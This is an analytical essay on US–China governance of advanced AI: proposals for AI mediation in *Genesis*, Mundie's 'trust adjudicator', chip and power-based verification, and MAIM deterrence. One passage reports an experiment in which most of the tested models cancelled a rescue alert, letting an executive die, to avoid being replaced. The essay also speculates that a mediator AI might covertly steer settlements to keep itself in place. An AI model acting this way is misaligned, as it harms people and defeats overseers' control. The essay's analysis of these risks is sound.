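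*Genesis* compares states to a couple in a bitter divorce. Each spouse knows that the other is selfish, so both can see the need for a mediator, and states may accept a "mechanical third party" for the same reason. The book describes AI as "immune to fear and favor". But a divorcing couple can choose a mediator who works for neither of them. If the most capable AI mediator came from an American company, China would have good reason to suspect it, and Americans would have the same reason to suspect a Chinese one. If each government used its own AI, the two would be bargaining with each other again, though more quickly.

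An experiment on how AI models act in an emergency also casts doubt on the idea that a machine has no interests of its own. Thomas Friedman, in *The one danger that should unite the US and China*, a 2025 column for The New York Times, quotes a Bloomberg account of the test, which researchers ran with the AI company Anthropic. The researchers told leading AI models that an executive was about to replace them with a model that had different goals. The models then learned that the executive was unconscious in a server room where heat and lack of oxygen would soon kill him. A rescue alert had already gone out, and the models could cancel it, though their instructions allowed this only for false alarms.

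More than half of the models cancelled the alert. They reasoned that they could avoid deletion if there was no rescue, and one called this "a clear strategic necessity".

The researchers gave the models a motive, so the result doesn't show how often a model would do this in ordinary use. The models also weren't trying to settle a dispute. But impartiality is the only reason the authors give for accepting a machine as mediator, and these models favored themselves. A mediator that expected one settlement to lead to its replacement might steer both sides towards a different one, and the negotiators might never find out.

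The greater worry in *Genesis* is what would happen if mediation succeeded. The book describes two possible crises of confidence. In the first, people who have learned how badly they correct their own mistakes may trust machines with too much power and then find it hard to admit this. In the second, people may lose confidence in themselves. If a machine ended an old conflict with terms that had always been possible, they would have to accept that they could have stopped the killing themselves, which *Genesis* says would be "crushing to human pride". The first crisis seems much more serious, because people may be unable to take back power they have given away, while most would surely accept some wounded pride in exchange for peace.

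The first crisis also raises the question of how mediation fits with *The Age of AI*, in which Kissinger and Schmidt wanted people to make every irreversible decision. The two ideas are compatible as long as the machine, like a divorce mediator, only proposes terms and can't force anyone to accept them. In the article the authors likewise say that human judgment must remain part of any use of force. But a leader who believes the machine has found the best possible terms will find it hard to reject them, particularly if nobody can follow its reasoning, so leaders could lose most of their real power to decide even if they keep it formally.

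### Alignment first

All this assumes an AI whose goals fit those of the people it serves. According to The Washington Times, the authors would rather artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses human intellect, not emerge unless people have properly aligned it. They add that "we also cannot rely solely on the supposition that machines will tame themselves". When Marketplace asked Mundie why, then, the authors didn't want to shut the technology down, he replied that a shutdown was "a lost cause" unless it included every actor on the planet.

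The authors also believe that no culture should dictate morality to another, so they want machines to learn different rules in each country. This is reasonable for a machine that teaches children or advises patients. But a mediator works between two countries, and learning each one's rules doesn't tell it what to do when those rules conflict, a problem the authors don't resolve.

Mundie's answer to the alignment problem is to have AI supervise AI. He told Marketplace that he and some people at OpenAI could see no other way to govern such systems over the long term. He then spent about four years on a plan for controlling AI, and he says the book's high-level proposals derive from that work. This is hard to reconcile with the warning about machines taming themselves, unless humans write the rules and can check that the supervising machine applies them.

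McCluskey, who already worried about the risks of AI, found *Genesis* "frustratingly abstract and vague" and couldn't tell whether it treats human extinction as worse than the end of democracy. The one part he considered clear and new was its suggestion that armies may stop targeting people because people will no longer affect the result of a war. He thought the account of current AI was the weakest part. *Genesis* predicts, for instance, that machine intelligence will at some stage resemble that of animals, which McCluskey says was plausibly true of the best systems for a short time around 2021 or 2022. He attributes some of this weakness to the delay between Kissinger's writing and publication.

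McCluskey still calls the book "somewhat important", though not mainly for its arguments. *Genesis* refers to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the dangers of superintelligence, without criticizing them. McCluskey expects Kissinger's name on the cover to lead some political and military leaders to take those dangers more seriously. That seems right. The lack of criticism also marks a change in tone from Kissinger's earlier article with Allison, which dismissed Yudkowsky's plan.

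### Mundie's trust adjudicator

Mundie has since supplied some of the missing detail. In the column he developed with Friedman, he proposes that the United States and China build a "trust adjudicator" into every AI system they make. This separate layer of software would check each action before the system could carry it out. It would first apply each country's written laws, which everywhere forbid acts such as theft, fraud and murder. Where no law applied, it would rely on doxa, a Greek term for the beliefs a community takes for granted, such as honesty and respect for human life.

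In remarks that Joly MacFie posted as *Craig Mundie and Tom Friedman on global AI governance*, Mundie himself describes the mechanism as a "wrapper around an existing AI". The wrapper has access to the AI's input and proposed output, and signs the output if it approves. Each country would write its own rules on its own page of "a giant curated wiki", without negotiating them with anyone. An AI working in India would follow India's page.

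The cleverest part of the plan is that it doesn't require the United States and China to negotiate a common moral code, which they would never agree on. The plan suits products that cross borders, such as Friedman's example of an artificial hip with Chinese AI inside. An American patient might accept the hip if the adjudicator held it to American rules.

It does much less to restrain AI in war. A country's laws forbid its citizens to steal, but they don't stop its spies from stealing secrets or its armed forces from attacking an enemy. If an American military AI running in the United States prepared to shut down a Chinese power station, the wiki's pages for the two countries would contradict each other. Each government would also have to trust that its rival had installed the adjudicator in its secret systems.

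The evidence that an adjudicator could make moral judgments is also thin. Mundie and colleagues trained a language model on 200 fables from two countries to give it basic moral reasoning, and Mundie said the small experiment "showed promise". Friedman gives no scores and no comparison with an untrained model. A system that can draw the right lesson from a fable may still miss a harmful plan that another AI has divided into many harmless-looking steps.

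Mundie heard related objections at Oxford in January 2025. As Benjamin Lang recounts in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Christopher Summerfield asked how people could teach human values to a machine that lacks the senses and instincts through which people grasp them. He also pointed out that in the past AI had become powerful before it became reliable, and wondered what a superintelligence might do in between. Philipp Koralus argued against relying on a single wise AI, since groups think well only when many independent people contribute. He preferred giving each citizen a personal AI adviser. Mundie replied that many developers would compete, so one AI was unlikely to rule without rivals. This doesn't fully answer Koralus, because all those rivals would still be subject to what Mundie, in the remarks MacFie posted, calls "one mechanism".

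Mundie wants to set the system up through three US–China working groups like those of nuclear arms control, one each for technology, law and diplomacy. Countries that joined would form a zone of trusted AI, and others would have to meet its standards to trade or connect with it. This is a better answer to Reiss's question about enforcement than *Genesis* offered, because losing access to the two largest AI powers would hurt a country, but it doesn't help if one of those two breaks the rules. The work does now have a base at Stanford University, where Mundie and Friedman presented the framework in January 2026. The Internet Society's *Entering a New Era of Human Civilization* (2026) describes a new research program there on trust in AI.

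By May 2026 Mundie had a narrower proposal. In *The U.S. and China Have a Common Foe* (2026), another of Friedman's columns, he wanted Washington and Beijing to control the distribution of AI tools that find and exploit software flaws, and to build defenses against them, "if only on this narrow issue". Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed systems so good at this that both companies limited who could use them. Mundie argues that the two countries had until then deterred each other in cyberspace because each could turn off the other's lights, but that small groups with the new tools would have no such reason to hold back.

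This idea is more realistic than putting a referee inside every machine. Neither government would have to trust the other's morals, and both would lose if criminals could cut off their electricity. The idea is also close to the bargain Kissinger and Allison had in mind in 2023. But private companies built these tools and decided who could have them, so Friedman wants seven American and Chinese companies to work on the problem alongside the two governments.

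## Whether rivals can verify and keep limits on AI

A government has little reason to keep a limit on AI if it can't tell whether its rival is doing the same. Kissinger and Allison left open what an inspector would examine. Researchers have since answered much of that question and found where inspection would fail.

### Counting chips

Training the most powerful models takes thousands of specialized chips running for months, and few companies can make those chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore register every new AI chip and track it to a data center.

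*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes how inspectors could check a data center. They would read each chip's unique identifier, look for signs of tampering, and compare the building's electricity use with what the declared chips should draw. Much higher use would probably mean the building contained undeclared chips.

Even a complete count of chips doesn't show what they are doing. An operator might claim to be running a finished model for customers while secretly training a new one. According to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), a statistical test on power-meter readings catches most disguised long training runs within a day. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) adds cameras, on-site inspectors and limits on how fast chips may exchange data,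 which would make secret training harder. The International Atomic Energy Agency already supplements its inspections with round-the-clock surveillance.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three, which rely on people, are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary espionage. States could start on the human layers fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. Cheats could probably get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress.

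### Chips that nobody has declared

Existing chips are the harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten use an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch could name the owners of 15.7 million, but it had traced only 15% of the total to specific buildings. It had looked only for large sites, and a serious inspectorate would find more, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

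Larger data centers are easier for inspectors to find. Their size is usually measured in H100s, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts and need cooling equipment that looks unusual on such a small building. One program for spotting data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. A site with 1,000 chips uses air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container. These comparisons assume that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

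Whether this matters depends on where a treaty sets its limit. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. If each H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a thousand of them would reach that limit in about 29 days, in a building that looks like a supermarket from above. Two other proposals set the limit at 10^27, which the same chips would take about 80 years to reach. So inspectors could probably enforce a high limit today but would struggle to enforce a low one.

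High limits don't stay useful for long, though, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a dangerous model. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit towards sizes that inspectors can't detect. The alternative is to restrict AI research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways to check such restrictions, including how to find covert projects. Kissinger and Allison's remark about advances in human minds applies much better to this research than to chips.

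### Secrets, weapons and war

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, broadly agree that traditional arms control is poorly suited to advanced AI. Two of the contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. They say its civilian and military uses are so similar and intermixed that inspectors who could tell them apart would also learn the other side's industrial and military secrets. By contrast, inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's conventional forces.

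This seems right about weapons but too pessimistic about training. An inspector can read a power meter without seeing anyone's algorithms, and Baker and colleagues chose methods that could keep models, data and code confidential. But software that hurries a general into a decision may run on a few servers in a command bunker, where no data center inspector will go. The new research therefore helps with the race to superintelligence that *Genesis* warns about, but does almost nothing to protect decision time.

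Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military AI recognizable by giving it distinct hardware, watermarks or safety protocols. Companies might join to win government contracts and avoid exclusion from markets. But a state could leave the watermark off a secret weapon, so the cartel would also need some inspections.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security said in a 2024 interview with the Carnegie Council that a ban on all military AI or autonomy was impractical because the technology is so widely available. He wanted different frameworks for different uses. But he compared the most advanced chips to weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, because governments can control them while leaving about 99% of AI applications alone.

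He also warned that countries may abandon limits on weapons once a war begins. After the First World War many people condemned unrestricted submarine warfare, yet the United States declared it within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Two rivals might verify a limit on military AI perfectly for ten years and still abandon it on the first day of a war, when leaders would most need the extra time to decide.

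### How much detection is enough

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats undetected, loses L if inspectors catch it, and neither gains nor loses if it keeps the agreement. If the chance of detection is p, cheating benefits the government on average when (1 − p)G is greater than pL. Inspectors therefore deter cheating only when p exceeds G/(G + L).

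As an illustration, if G is 3 and L is 1, the chance of detection must exceed 75%. If the prize is superintelligence and G rises to 9, the chance of detection must exceed 90%. Inspections that are good enough for a modest agreement could therefore be too weak for an ambitious one.

Governments can respond by adding checks. Four independent checks that each catch half of all violations would together catch about 94%. Real checks are less independent, because a government that can frighten whistleblowers can also coach the staff whom inspectors interview. The other option is to make violators lose more when they are caught. If L also rises to 9, a 50% chance of detection is enough. Schmidt's next proposal relied on the second option.

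### Schmidt's turn to deterrence

In *Genesis*, published in November 2024, Schmidt asked the United States and China to manage the dangers of AI through a joint protocol, in the spirit of Cold War arms control. Four months later, he gave priority to deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), written with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states would deter a rival's bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage its AI projects.

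Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* explains the reasoning behind MAIM. Great powers will fear for their survival if one rival builds a superintelligence alone, so they will use force to stop it. Under MAIM, a state would first spy on the rival's project. If the rival continued, the state could covertly corrupt its work, then attack its data centers or their power supply with cyberweapons, and bomb them as a last resort. Each government would expect this treatment, so none could count on finishing first. The three authors want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, and to build data centers far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and neither side could check that the other had stopped.

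In *Genesis*, the fear of such sabotage made the race worse. Under MAIM, the leader would face the threat too, and a lead is worth much less if every project stays exposed. This resembles the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, under which each superpower left itself open to attack. Hendrycks wants states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.

The comparison with mutual assured destruction is weaker. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would strike before anyone had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics that Schmidt did not sign, and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program.

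MAIM also brought Schmidt's position close to that of Yudkowsky, whom Kissinger had dismissed. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, wrote in 2023 that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He wanted the airstrikes to enforce an international agreement, but under MAIM countries could launch them without one.

### The objections to MAIM

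Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, objects that MAIM has no clear red line, whereas mutual assured destruction has one, a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM's red line is the point at which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. They add that vague threats can work too. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a large enough cyberattack without saying how large, and no rival has taken down the US power grid. The example doesn't quite fit, because a country that shuts down a power grid knows it has done so, while a laboratory that automates its research bit by bit might cross the line without noticing, or deny it sincerely.

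David Abecassis, another critic, thinks this last stage could take only days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections range from months to years. Nobody can know in advance who is right, and a government that believed Abecassis would want to strike earlier, perhaps on poor evidence.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND make a more damaging objection. A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or a rival sabotages it, so it may as well try. In the illustration above, L is then little more than the money the state has wasted. If G is 9 and L is 0.5, the chance of being stopped must exceed about 95% to deter the state.

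Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM would still slow the rival down, force it to spend money on protection and reveal its intentions, after which other states could justify harsher steps. This answer is reasonable, but it relies mostly on the harsher steps for deterrence. The threat works well only if a state could lose more than its data centers, and making such a threat risks a wider war.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that MAIM would also require laboratories to secure their models against terrorists while leaving them open enough for rival governments to spy on and sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that progress in hardware and algorithms would probably make it temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only for "some years", in which states could build something more verifiable.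 They argue that wary rivals won't accept inspections without a strong reason, which deterrence would supply. They are also partly right to say that critics often blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would bring.

In the RAND–Perry World House collection, James Fearon questions whether states need to be this afraid. He doubts that even very advanced AI could find and destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons, or stop every missile launched in reply. If he is right, a country that loses the race would still have its deterrent. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe, so a mistaken fear could still start a war.

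Mueller has since recommended nearly the opposite of MAIM. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, so that a rival would gain little from attacking. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A country can start building resilience alone and without threatening anyone. But if the United States became very hard to sabotage, China would lose the only means MAIM gives it of restraining the United States.

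### Ferguson's case for détente

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution and Kissinger's biographer, prioritizes agreement over threats. He wrote it in June, two months after Anthropic disclosed its restricted hacking model, Mythos, when China had nothing comparable. Ferguson fears that Beijing might act before the United States used its advantage, most likely by taking control of Taiwan and its chip factories. Beijing might not need to invade and could start by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that a rival's readiness to strike first will keep the peace, but Ferguson expects it to cause a crisis.

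Ferguson wants an arms control agreement that covers AI, as Kissinger did in the last year of his life. He also wants a regime to stop the spread of "Mythos-level models" and a binding agreement by American companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. The Soviet Union waited to discuss limits until it had caught up in strategic weapons, but Ferguson thinks China should talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable.

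China could draw the opposite conclusion. The 1972 agreement froze the Soviet Union with more missile silos than the United States, but a freeze on models like Mythos would have left China without any. Ferguson says the two countries have a "duopoly on advanced AI", but by his own account the United States has a temporary monopoly on the models he most wants to control. Washington would need to offer something in return, and he suggests only general self-restraint. He also doesn't explain how either side would verify the deal.

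Ferguson is more doubtful at the end of his paper than in his proposal. People built an atomic bomb little more than five years after physicists explained nuclear fission in 1939, but the first nuclear power station didn't open until 1951, and the world now has about 12,300 warheads and 436 reactors. Ferguson isn't sure that President Trump or his successor has the skill to negotiate a meaningful détente.

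### Whether two powers can decide for everyone

Kissinger and Allison thought Washington and Beijing had a short time to reach a deal before others caught up. Ferguson cites Anthropic's own estimate that open-source models, foreign programs and uncontrolled actors would match Mythos within six to 18 months, and he thinks OpenAI's GPT 5.5 may have matched it already. Open-weight models are the hardest of these to contain because anyone can download and run them.

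The talks that led to the 1972 agreements took thirty months. If negotiators took that long over a particular AI model, people everywhere would have downloaded its equivalent long before the talks ended, and no government can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

The two governments still have power over future models because the leading developers are American or Chinese. If both required dangerous models to stay closed, new open ones would appear much more slowly. Beijing would have to ask its companies to stop giving away their best models, and Washington would have to restrain companies it has so far declined to regulate. The two powers may be able to start an agreement on their own, but they couldn't enforce it alone, because the chip register would also need Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, none of which had a place in Kissinger and Allison's talks between two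 AI superpowers.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held a first round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and, according to the White House, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a statement of principle, without inspections or penalties.

The next written step came in September 2026, when Xi visited President Trump in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which match closely. Each provides for a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese text calls the subject "AI" rather than "super intelligence", which here is only Trump's preferred name for AI and doesn't mean a machine that outthinks people. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China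 agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the dialogue would meet by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

These steps are modest, but they are close to the first steps *The Age of AI* called for, and neither government loses much if the other fails to call. The leaders' remarks were further apart than the texts. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control. It also reports that they planned to meet twice more that year, at international summits in China and the United States.

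The written passages that set up the dialogue and the incident channel do not include Xi's remark about human control, so the remark is not binding. They also set no limits on AI systems and do not provide for inspection, so each government could carry them out in full and still build whatever systems it likes.
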